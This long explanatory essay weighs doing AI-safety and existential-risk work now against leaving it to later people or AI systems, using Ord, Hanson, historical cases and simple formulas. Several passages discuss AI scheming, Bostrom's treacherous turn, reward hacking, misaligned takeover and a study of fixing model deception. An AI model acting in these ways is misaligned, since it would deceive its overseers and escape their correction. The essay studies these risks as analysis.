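# When to leave work on reducing risk to later, better-equipped people and AI systems

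## The choice between working now and leaving work to others later

Anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe has to decide both what work to do and when to do it. A government can negotiate a treaty before or after anyone has built the weapon it covers. A researcher can look for a safeguard today, while the danger is still vague, or in ten years, when it may be clear and close. Deferral means leaving risk-reducing work undone now so that the same people or others can do it later.

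The small literature on this question is mostly about existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity would never recover. Toby Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at existential risk*, set out the main considerations. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt put some of them into equations in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. Both wrote mainly with human successors in mind, but AI systems have since begun to do research and may do some of the later work.

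*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example from medicine. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches by hand today for molecules that might become drugs makes a difference only until that AI arrives, because its output will then far exceed hers. If the wait is five years, patients may benefit from her finds during that time, but a funder should expect a limited return from expanding the manual search.

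The example supports leaving the search for promising molecules until later, but not obviously the trials or the hospitals and regulators that run them. Elsewhere in the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse list drug development among the fields that AI would speed up less, because it depends on slow or expensive experiments. An AI system might propose thousands of promising molecules in a week, but doctors would still need years to test the best of them on patients. Many projects similarly combine work that can wait with work that may not, which is easy to miss when asking whether the whole project can wait.

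### Aligned and misaligned AI

A sceptic could extend the drug example to almost every problem. Discussing that argument requires two terms. An AI system is aligned when it pursues the goals its developers or users intend, and misaligned when it pursues others. Mild misalignment is familiar from ordinary life. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives the example of people who hand their investments to a financial adviser although they would rather not pay the adviser's fees. The client accepts the mismatch because the adviser knows more and the client can move the money elsewhere. People who rely on a misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, may have no alternative to switch to.

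As MacAskill and Moorhouse present the sceptic's view, only alignment deserves work today. If superintelligence turns out catastrophically misaligned, the sceptic argues, it will take over and no other preparation will have mattered. If it turns out aligned, people can use it to solve their remaining problems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the conclusion for a few problems. For example, they expect nanotechnology to come late and see limited value in preparing for it now, though they would still like some people to build up expertise. They reject the conclusion for many other problems, because some dangers arrive before aligned superintelligence and some remedies work only if applied beforehand. Even under the sceptic's argument, alignment work should not wait for aligned superintelligence. It is harder to say whether alignment research can wait for AI help, because that help would come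 from the kind of system whose alignment is in doubt.

### Three things that go by the name of waiting

Someone who says a problem "can wait" may mean any of three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

She may mean to save her own labour or money for later. In Ord's simple version, she works for an hour today, invests the pay at a few per cent a year above inflation, and after two or three decades can buy two hours of work. At 3%, the money doubles in a little over 23 years. She remains responsible for the problem. Her plan fails if she loses interest, if the money disappears, or if no work it could buy by then would still help.

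She may instead mean to leave the work to others who would do it anyway. Ord imagines a person who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer and then learns that mainstream AI research would have done the same work without her. She could have spent those ten years on something else. No fund builds up in this case, and leaving the work to others only works if she is right about what they will do. If every group that could take on a problem expects another group to do it, the problem goes unaddressed.

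Or she may want to delay the dangerous technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries could agree to hold back, at least for a time, from launching probes to settle other star systems, so that society can first use superintelligence to think about how to govern such settlement. This kind of agreement moves the deadline, the date by which a solution must be in use to prevent the harm. It also requires early work, because diplomats have to negotiate it before the first launch. Wanting to slow a technology down is therefore compatible with wanting safety research on it to start at once. Only the saver and the researcher who steps aside are deferring work, and slowing the technology makes both of their choices safer.

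### Who would do the work later

The later actors could be the researchers, officials and funders of the next decade, with or without AI assistance. Researchers at the leading AI companies already use AI this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how much agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, help its staff. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over.

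The far end of the range is AI systems that work largely alone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) outlines such a programme. Many copies of one AI agent work with human researchers to align the next, more capable agent. That agent then helps to align its own successor, and humans hand over a larger fraction of the research over successive rounds. Each round ends with an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (roughly, pretending to cooperate while hiding its own aims). The plan also requires that the first agent is not scheming.

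Writers on the subject claim that people or machines that come later will have several advantages. They will be closer to the threat in time, which Ord compares to being closer in space, since distant things are harder to make out and to get hold of. They will also have tools that don't exist yet and more information, including which risks turned out to matter and which ones others have already dealt with. Ord has not measured the difference, but for reasons like these he thinks it "quite plausible" that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

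Cotton-Barratt expects that in a richer world, many people will be in a position to work on risks that arrive late. He sees this as a reason to start now on risks that might arrive early, since only people working today can address those. The EA Forum's short overview, *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, makes the same point and adds that building capacity now may increase the total effort later.

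All these advantages depend on a condition. The later actors must be present, able and still in control before the harm occurs.

The people expected to do the work later may not be there to do it, sometimes for ordinary reasons. Cotton-Barratt notes the chance that "we will not be around to face later risks", or that unforeseen events will ruin long preparations. Ord worries that an organisation or a whole movement might collapse.

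How much AI can help depends on the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet models have improved quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A claim that AI will soon be able to help therefore needs to specify whether it means, for example, writing the code for an experiment or deciding which experiment would settle a safety question.

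When people leave a problem to later AI systems, the condition they most easily take for granted is that someone who wants the problem solved will control those systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a group of power-seeking humans who use AI of middling capability to gain complete control of a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence might be able to work out exactly how to restore the balance of power, but that group would own it. A takeover by misaligned AI would likewise put the wrong party in control of the help that people were counting on for every problem they had set aside.

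### Why the speed of AI matters to the deadline

How long later actors will have depends partly on how fast AI advances. METR spent eleven weeks with internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Luisa Rodriguez summarises the result in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI). METR's best guess is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The AI mostly assisted staff rather than working independently, according to the findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

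Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. People also disagree about what the public evidence shows. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded with a forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, answers that data on real use inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter research tasks than such forecasts assume.

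The dispute matters here because faster progress brings sooner both the AI systems that can help with research and the ones that need safeguards. Rodriguez adds that each new model arrives after a shorter interval, which leaves less time to verify that it is safe before it starts helping to build the next one. A person who defers alignment work to future AI systems is betting that the useful systems will arrive early enough for researchers to check them and put them to work before the dangerous ones appear.

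### A rough test

Neither Ord nor Cotton-Barratt reduces the choice between now and later to a single inequality, but a crude one helps to keep its parts separate. Let a unit of work be worth E1 if somebody does it now and E2 if somebody does it later. Let B be what the early work adds to later work, for example through data, trained people or a method that others can extend. Let q be the chance that somebody does the later work, does it well and finishes it in time. Deferral wins if

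q × E2 > E1 + B.

B here is an average over all futures, including those in which nobody uses the early results, so it needs no further discount for that possibility.

Waiting is better when q is above the break-even value, (E1 + B) / E2. With E1 = 1 and E2 = 10, which is roughly Ord's ratio, the break-even value is 10% if early work adds nothing to later work (B = 0) and 50% if B = 4. The table gives the break-even value for a few other cases, with E1 fixed at 1.

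| Value of later work (E2) | B = 0 | B = 1 | B = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 67% | waiting never wins |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 25% |

People who argue for waiting usually argue about E2, but the table suggests that B deserves at least as much attention, because it can reverse the answer by itself. Cotton-Barratt also found that one assumption could reverse the answer when he compared safety work aimed at AI that comes soon with work aimed at AI that comes late. With the same group's estimates, his two models favour different work. The model that favours work on early AI assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do. The one that favours work on late AI assumes that work today raises all future work in proportion. He thinks the truth is somewhere between them.

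People also tend to overestimate q, because it depends on several conditions all holding. Suppose somebody gives an 80% chance that the later actors will be present, 80% that they will be able if present, and 80% that they will still be in control if both of those hold. The product is about 51%, barely enough to justify waiting when E2 = 10 and B = 4. At 70% each, the product is 34%, which is too low to justify waiting.

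The inequality fits best where the same unit of labour can be used at either date, as with the saver's money or a funder's budget. A researcher who expects others to do the work regardless has to adapt it. Her early work counts only for what it achieves beyond theirs, and by stepping aside she gains the value of whatever she does instead. Ord's ratio of less than a tenth already allows for the chance that somebody else would have done the work anyway, so she should take care not to count that chance twice.

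In the drug example, the manual search has a modest E1, the benefit to patients in the years before the AI arrives. Its B is close to zero, because the many candidates found later make the early ones redundant. Waiting can therefore be better even when q is low. The same chemist could instead carefully record, in a form that a computer can use, how thousands of molecules behave in the laboratory. E1 may be lower for this work, since a dataset doesn't treat patients. But as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, good data from a field can let developers train useful AI for that field sooner, and that benefit belongs in B. If it is large enough, she should start now.

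## Why work done far in advance loses value

Ord calls the main drawback of early work nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would work against it. Someone who starts early has to guess at things that a later worker will know.

In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord describes a researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. That decade can be wasted in several ways. Another risk may turn out to matter more. She may have chosen the wrong part of AI risk, for instance technical work when rules for AI research would have helped more. Others may do the same work anyway, or people may later build tools that make it easy.

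Ord faults her for leaving herself "unnecessarily at the mercy of bad luck" when she could have done the work later and better informed, not for failing to foresee any of this. The criticism applies to work aimed at one danger or one remedy. Money and political influence lose less value when acquired far in advance, because their owner can redirect them once the danger becomes clearer.

### How a tenth could come about

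Ord's figure of less than a tenth for specific early research is a judgement rather than a measurement, but a similar figure doesn't require extremely pessimistic assumptions.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that she has picked the right risk and a 60% chance that she has picked the right part of it. Suppose she also sees a 50% chance that nobody else would have done the work, and a 50% chance that later tools won't make it easy. If these chances are independent, the probability that her work escapes every kind of waste is

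0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09.

None of her doubts is worse than a coin toss, yet together they remove 91% of the expected value.

Multiplying the percentages overstates the loss if one surprise can cause several kinds of waste. For example, engineers might build AI in a way she did not foresee, which could make her part of the problem irrelevant and also supply tools that replace her methods. With the same four percentages but as much overlap as possible, her work would have a 50% chance of escaping every kind of waste.

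Later work can lose value too. If early work keeps 9% of its value, it is worth less than a tenth as much as later work only if the later work keeps more than 90% of its value. If the later work keeps only 60%, the early work is worth 0.09 / 0.6, or 15% as much.

The figure also depends on how far off the danger is. Ord's one-tenth estimate was meant for a wait of 25 to 35 years, so it doesn't fit a threat three years away. He relied on a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among leading AI researchers, the median date was 2050. Someone much closer to a danger might put the four chances at 90%, 80%, 70% and 70%, in which case the work keeps about 35% of its value.

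### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years that most work on controlling advanced AI should wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by a group that studies the future of AI, he agrees that AI will eventually deserve a lot of effort. But he would wait by default, because people will know more later and saved resources will grow, and he thinks anyone who wants to start early has to show why the case is an exception.

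Hanson's main reason is that people can't do much to control a system until they have a concrete one to study. He gives the example of engineers who go through a nuclear plant's design, ask what happens if this pipe bursts or that strut breaks, and change the design accordingly. Hanson accepts this kind of anticipation, even though most of the accidents the engineers imagine never happen. But they could not do this analysis with only an abstract idea of a power plant.

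Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, applies the point to an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. Hanson answers that owners and governments already face coups by human managers and generals, and that their usual defences mostly work. He would rather invest money now and spend the larger sum on analysis once people can see how AI systems do those tasks.

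Hanson's best-known illustration is that people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century (*AI Risk Again*, 2023). *Foom update* (Hanson 2022) makes the same point about someone in the year 1000 trying to plan for cars or international courts. In the interview, he extends it to training specialists. He thinks the time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time until people need it, and that starting ten times too early would be "crazy".

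Hanson allows for an exception, which he and Eliezer Yudkowsky call "foom". In this scenario, one AI system finds a breakthrough that quickly takes it from insignificance to more power than the rest of the world combined. Nobody could correct the system afterwards or know beforehand when the breakthrough was coming, so any useful work would have to be done early.

How much this exception matters depends on what Hanson calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few big jumps. Suppose the expected wait for human-level AI is 200 years. If AI will arrive through a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, it has a 0.5% chance of arriving next year, and Hanson agrees that this might justify acting now. If AI instead requires thousands of small advances, it will arrive much closer to the 200-year average and is far less likely to arrive next year.

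He expects progress to come mostly from small advances. He takes research citations and the history of locomotives as evidence that a few big innovations account for only a small part of progress. He accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump, but no larger than other jumps in seventy years of computing.

Hanson thinks that if progress is gradual, most AI problems will appear on a small scale before it is too late. Car makers, similarly, could wait for actual crashes before deciding how to prevent them, because each crash was small. Until then, he thinks a few people should keep track of the problem and tell everyone else when it is time to act. He suggests that ten might be enough and that a hundred probably would be.

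Hanson thinks more people than that could do harm. Enthusiasts have been announcing the age of space colonisation for fifty years, and the public has learned to ignore them. He worries that early alarm about AI will likewise make people slower to respond when the danger is real.

### Replies to Hanson

In 2017, Hanson wrote that foom still seemed to be the main reason for society to worry about AI risk now. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, drafted a reply that August and published it later as *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. He lists four reasons to hurry that don't require one AI to leap ahead of the rest:

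- Human property rights may not survive once AI systems are far more capable than people.
- Alignment may make an AI much more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level systems are unaligned, aligned ones may never catch up with them.
- AI systems may take over the economy slowly by their own standards but quickly by human ones, which would leave little time to solve alignment.
- Superintelligent AI may follow soon after human-level AI and be able to manipulate people's beliefs and values. Secure property would not protect a person from that.

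The list is "disjunctive" because any one of these reasons would be enough. The third weakens Hanson's argument the most, since it is compatible with his picture of gradual progress but not with the claim that such progress leaves plenty of time.

In the comments, Hanson replied that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it, so a large push after the warning signs appear could replace a long early effort. Dai doubted that the push would work, because he thought safe alignment might depend on hard philosophical problems that could take a century to solve, and that starting with a clear ten-year warning would be "pretty hopeless".

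Dai also questioned the idea of saving resources for later. A researcher who doesn't work on alignment today does not add a researcher later. A funder can save money, but he expected there to be plenty of money by then and too few people able to use it. If he was right, the return on waiting is much lower than the growth of an investment fund suggests.

Dai did concede that he knew of no really good argument that human-level AI would come within a few decades.

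Another critique, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), responds to the year-1500 example. It accepts that people know too little about future AI to control it well, and that in this respect they resemble planners in 1500. But it argues that people now face three things those planners did not: something far more intelligent than any human team, likely extinction if they fail to control it, and a deadline within a decade or two.

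This reply explains why someone would want to start early, but it doesn't show that starting early would help. Someone in 1500 who knew that the atomic bomb would arrive in 1520 would have had good reason to prepare but wouldn't have known how. To answer Hanson fully, his critics also need examples of problems that people can usefully study before they know what the final system will look like.

Researchers can describe some faults and look for remedies without knowing a system's detailed design. For example, many possible AI systems would learn by maximising a reward signal, a number that measures how well the system is doing. Any such system might find a way to raise the number without doing what its designers wanted.

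The critics also doubt that warnings will come. In the discussion under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson argued that businesses track their revenue closely and would investigate if unhappy customers began to leave. A commenter answered that a misaligned superintelligence would have no reason to hurt the company's revenue before its takeover had succeeded. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, calls this a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once nobody can resist it. Car crashes gave warning because a car can't hide its defects until it is on the motorway. Hanson's argument is stronger for failures of that kind than for those an AI would have a motive to conceal.

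### Hanson's premises after 2023

The premise that AI is far away has held up worst. In 2019, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century off. In his exchange with Dai, he also offered to bet against estimates from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and 35% within twenty. Neither period has ended, so Hanson may still win such a bet. But by OpenAI's estimate, its agents already complete many short research tasks on their own, which makes a wait of a century much harder to defend.

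Hanson's advice depends heavily on this premise. When his interviewers described technical work aimed at AI that resembles current systems, he said he had no objection to it if current techniques were likely to produce human-level AI within twenty years. Someone who finds that likely can accept much of the rest of his argument and still start that work now.

Researchers also now have concrete systems to examine in the language models that companies sell. By Hanson's own standard, work on controlling those models is no longer premature, though it may still be too early to study a superintelligence built in some other way.

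In March 2023, *AI Risk Again* argued that the new chatbots were especially unlike the AI people feared, a self-improving agent with broad abilities and hidden intentions. Companies have since turned language models into agents and used them to speed up AI research, so the difference is smaller now.

Hanson's premise of gradual progress has held up better. No AI has leapt from insignificance to more power than everyone else combined, and the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic is nothing like foom. But he expected gradual progress to mean a long wait and ample notice, and even smooth progress can leave only a few years to act.

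It is too early to say whether warnings will come in time. Failures in today's models can alert people to larger failures of the same type, but the critics worried about failures that stay hidden.

### Early action on nuclear weapons and DNA

Hanson's planner in 1500 is imaginary, but some people have tried to prevent a new technology's dangers years in advance. Katja Grace studied two cases in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. She looked for efforts with the features that make AI safety work seem unpromising. In such efforts, people start at least fifteen years ahead and get little feedback on whether they are succeeding. The danger is new and hard to predict, few leading scientists are worried about it, and the remedy has little use if the danger never comes.

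Her first case was the physicist Leó Szilárd, who by 1934 had patented the nuclear chain reaction and anticipated its use in explosives. This was four years before anyone discovered fission and eleven years before the first atomic bomb. The British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016).

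According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's findings, Szilárd correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could power a bomb thousands of times stronger than existing ones, and that such bombs could matter in the conflict with Germany. But his patent neither hid the technology nor brought it to the military's attention, and it isn't clear which of these he wanted.

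Szilárd had more success in 1939 and 1940, when he and his colleagues persuaded physicists and journal editors to withhold sensitive results. The effort largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on publishing a paper about the neutrons released by fission, which led several powers to start weapons programmes. MIRI judges that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, though it fell far behind the American one for other reasons. Szilárd and Albert Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, but the committee Roosevelt set up does not appear to have caused the American programme to speed up later. MIRI cautions that nobody had separately vetted these conclusions.

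Szilárd picked the right risk in 1934, so he avoided the first of Ord's four kinds of waste, but he lacked an effective remedy. By 1939, physicists had discovered fission, and he could see which results were dangerous and whom to persuade. This fits Ord's claim that the best way to act is hard to see far in advance, even for someone who sees the threat clearly. It also fits Hanson's advice to have a few people track a problem, since Szilárd had been thinking about chain reactions for five years when fission made them urgent.

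H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* described atomic weapons in 1914, before the discovery of the neutron, but it was wrong about how they would work. Its bombs are small but burn indefinitely and leave old battlefields uninhabitable. Anyone who had designed defences against them would have prepared for the wrong weapon. AI Impacts counts the novel as only a moderately good example of early action, partly because Wells may not have written it to reduce the danger.

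*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) examines a case in which scientists acted much closer to the threat. By the early 1970s, biologists could combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that this might create new pathogens, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments, and researchers everywhere complied. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety guidelines under which most of the work could resume.

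Asilomar is a well-known model of scientists dealing with a risk in advance, but Grace found little evidence that its participants were looking far ahead. They worried about experiments that were already possible. One organiser, David Baltimore, recalled that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away.

The conference met its immediate aims, but the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. Scientists still disagree about whether the participants should have known better. A strain of bacteria designed not to survive outside the laboratory also proved hardier than researchers had believed. They prepared for the wrong thing even though they were close to the threat, which is a reason to doubt that later work would keep over 90% of its value. One benefit of the guidelines was that they made the many newcomers who handled microbes carelessly learn laboratory safety.

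These cases can't show how often very early action works. Szilárd's patent is the only one in which someone clearly tried to act about a decade or more ahead. AI Impacts points out that if such successes are rare, it matters whether people usually fail or hardly ever try, and a handful of cases can't settle that. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six roughly comparable cases of private actors coordinating to reduce a technology's risks, including Asilomar and Szilárd's 1939 efforts. Such efforts seem more likely when the risk is salient. If so, the record will contain few very early attempts, whatever their chances of success would have been.

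### What became of early AI safety research

AI safety research offers a more direct test. *Timeline of AI safety* records a shift in the mid-2010s from forecasting towards technical problems, followed in 2016 by the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One problem the paper describes is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers intended. Developers who train language models with rewards still struggle with it. In this case, researchers found an important part of the problem years before today's models existed.

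Other early concerns apply less well to language models. One was that an AI would follow instructions too literally, with disastrous results. Language models usually understand ordinary requests, although a model can understand a request and still not do what the person wanted. Some researchers also worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, partly to keep an AI from being swayed by tiny chances of enormous rewards or punishments. That work has had little visible influence on how companies train language models. In 2019, Hanson credited these researchers with pushing decision theory in neglected directions, but he saw this as a benefit to decision theory, whether or not it helped with AI.

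One of Christiano's proposals has lasted better. As interviewers described it to Hanson, people would use a combination of AI systems to check the safety of a slightly smarter one, then repeat the process. The automated alignment programmes that researchers discuss in 2026 are much like this, with each generation of AI agents helping to align the next. Christiano designed his approach for AI similar to the neural networks of the time, which may be why it still applies.

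Such examples show that early work can address the right problem, but not how much difference it made. AI companies might have discovered reward hacking as soon as they trained their models with rewards, and the need to check systems smarter than their staff might have led them to something like Christiano's proposal. In 2026, an EA Forum curator highlighted Ord's essay again and asked whether people had divided their efforts well in the decade after he wrote it. One reader thought that big problems still lacked enough talented and powerful people, and that efforts to recruit more had repeatedly lost energy and resources. This opinion about the whole movement doesn't settle how much later researchers would have had to rediscover if the early ones had waited.

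## How improving research tools change the best time to start

Ord argues that early work can be wasted partly because people may later build tools that make the same work easy. If tools improve at a steady rate, a researcher can calculate how long to wait for better ones. Astronomers have made this calculation for computers, and writers on space travel have made it for starships.

### Waiting for a faster computer

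Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when an astronomer with a fixed budget should buy a computer for a long calculation. The paper was partly a joke, but its mathematics is sound. The computing power that a given sum could buy was doubling every 18 months, a trend known as Moore's law. An astronomer with a 40-month calculation could therefore wait two years, buy a new machine and finish at about the same time as a colleague who had started at once.

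The argument applies to any task whose tools improve. Suppose a task takes W months at today's speed, speed doubles every D months, and the researcher has to keep whatever tools she has when she starts. If she waits s months, she finishes at

s + W × 2^(−s/D).

The first term is the wait, and the second is the time the work takes, which shrinks as the tools improve. At first, each month of waiting shortens the work by about W × ln 2 / D months, where ln 2 (the natural logarithm of 2) is about 0.69. Waiting helps only if each month of it shortens the work by more than a month, so W has to exceed D / ln 2, or about 1.44 × D. Under Moore's law that threshold is 26 months, so a shorter calculation will finish soonest if it starts immediately.

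For a longer task, the wait that gives the earliest finish is

(D / ln 2) × ln(W × ln 2 / D).

The best time to start is as soon as the whole task would take D / ln 2 months with the tools then on sale, or about 1.44 times the doubling time, D. Someone who follows this rule won't wait forever, even though better tools are always on the way.

Gottbrath and colleagues consider a calculation that would take 41.2 months on a 1999 machine. Waiting a year and then computing for 26 months is the fastest plan, and it saves a little over three months. The gains are larger when tools improve faster. If a project would take 60 months with current tools (W = 60) and tools double in speed every 12 months (D = 12), the researcher should start after 21.5 months and will finish at 38.8 months instead of 60. She could wait almost 58 months and still finish by month 60, because the work would then take only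 about two months.

Astronomers applied the rule to real plans. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a work on inferring the insides of stars from their vibrations, cites it when discussing the next computer to build. Processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since its author's group had finished their last one.

### Ships that overtake each other

The same problem arises for a crew that sets out for another star, because a faster ship may leave later and pass them. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an incentive trap, in which a civilisation may keep putting off the voyage as long as travellers expect to be overtaken. He found that there is still a best time to leave. According to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), his result for a six-light-year trip to Barnard's Star, with growth of about 1.4% a year, was to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145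 years.

These figures fit the formula above if the speed of ships grows at about 0.7% a year, half the 1.4% Kennedy gives. That would make sense if his rate refers to the energy available for travel, since the energy needed to move a ship rises with the square of its speed. The figures also imply that a ship leaving today would take nearly 12,000 years.

A starship is a clear case of tools that are fixed at the start, because the voyagers' technology stays the same after they leave while their resources run down (Kennedy 2013). Kennedy also argued that only the first arrivals can count on a return, which gives rival groups a reason to compete over departure dates. Safety work differs because the world gets the safeguard whichever team finishes it first. A researcher who is overtaken loses only her own effort, whereas colonists who arrive second may find the planet occupied.

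Both versions assume that progress continues at the same rate for the whole wait. Physical limits can prevent this. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) considers light-driven sails that could reach the Alpha Centauri system 20 years after launch. The system is a little over four light years away and nothing can travel faster than light, so all future progress could shorten the trip by at most about 16 years, and there would be little point in waiting decades for a better sail.

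### Upgrading the tools midway

A researcher who uses AI through a subscription is not in the position of a starship crew. She gets the new model when the company releases it, even if she is halfway through a project. Her speed at time t is then 2^(t/D) times today's speed, and the work she completes between a start at s and a finish at T is

(D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 2^(s/D)).

Setting this equal to W gives the finish date:

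T = D × log₂(2^(s/D) + W × ln 2 / D).

A later start s always means a later finish T, but the finish is delayed by less than the length of the wait. In the example with W = 60 and D = 12, a researcher who starts now finishes after 25.9 months, and one who skips the first year finishes after 29.4. The work she would have done in that first year would take 17.3 months at today's speed, but only three and a half months with the tools available after month 26.

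| Start after (months) | Finish with tools fixed at the start | Finish with tools upgraded | Months of work with tools upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| 6 | 48.4 | 27.4 | 21.4 |
| 12 | 42.0 | 29.4 | 17.4 |
| 24 | 39.0 | 34.8 | 10.8 |
| 36 | 43.5 | 42.2 | 6.2 |

The first month of waiting costs about a week of delay. After two years, a further month costs more than half a month.

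If she skips the first year, she frees twelve months for other work but finishes 3.5 months later. She has to work those extra 3.5 months, so she saves 8.5 months overall. If a month of her time is always worth the same, waiting is better as long as each month of delay does less harm than about 2.4 months of her other work does good. But if the project is a safeguard that has to be in use by month 27, waiting is a bad choice however useful her other work is.

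It also matters whether the tools would speed up that other work. If it is a second programming project, she gains nothing overall by doing it first, because whichever project comes second gets the faster tools. If it is interviews with officials, which take a year whenever she does them, she finishes sooner by doing them first, because the programming tools improve in the meantime. If she programs first, she finishes the programming at month 25.9 and the interviews at month 37.9. If she interviews first, she finishes both by month 29.4.

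MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if technology advances ten times as fast while people think and talk at their usual speed, it is as though technology advanced at the old rate but everyone was awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would then have very little time for work that depends on conversation, so it is better to do that work beforehand.

### Why task length is the wrong doubling time

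To use the formula, a researcher needs a value for D. The best-known candidate comes from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has been doubling every few months, but it doesn't measure how fast anyone does research. An AI that moves from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks does not halve the time a project takes, because the project also includes choosing the question, waiting for experiments and checking the results.

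The gap between the two measures is large. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while METR's best guess for Anthropic's pace of improvement was only a doubling in a year.

If that rate continued and applied to a researcher's own project, D would be 12 months, as in the example. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to a D of about 32 months at the slow end and 7.6 at the fast end. If she can upgrade her tools as she works, skipping the first year of the 60-month task would delay the finish by 5.6 months at the slow end and 2.9 at the fast end, so the trade looks similar across the range. The rate matters much more if her tools are fixed when she starts, because waiting then brings the finish forward only if W is above a threshold, which falls from about 46 months at the slow end to 11 at the fast end.

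Measures of how much people use AI are no better as values for D. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. This doesn't mean research had become four times as fast, and OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such figures because tasks that agents can't do take up a growing share of researchers' time and experiments need scarce computing power. Its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

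Growth in the inputs to AI training can be misleading in the same way. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) combines two trends: the computing power available to AI companies doubles every seven months, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. Together, these trends double "effective compute" about every 3.7 months, but a researcher who waits that long won't necessarily work twice as fast.

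Lermen also argues that recursive self-improvement could shorten the doubling times. If D shrank too, waiting would delay any given project less, though the deadline would also move closer. He expects the speed-up to favour capabilities work over safety work, because a computer can score capabilities work more easily. Safety researchers should therefore be wary of using a doubling time from capabilities progress.

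### AI systems on safety problems with a score

The strongest evidence for waiting comes from problems where a test can show whether a fix works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to fix ten known faults in small, openly available language models. The faults included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests.

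For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) and received a score on three to five tests. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the method had closed. The agent then tried again, with access to what the other agents had found. A method had to improve the results on every test to score above zero overall. Chen and colleagues barred the agents from copying a stronger model's answers and threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

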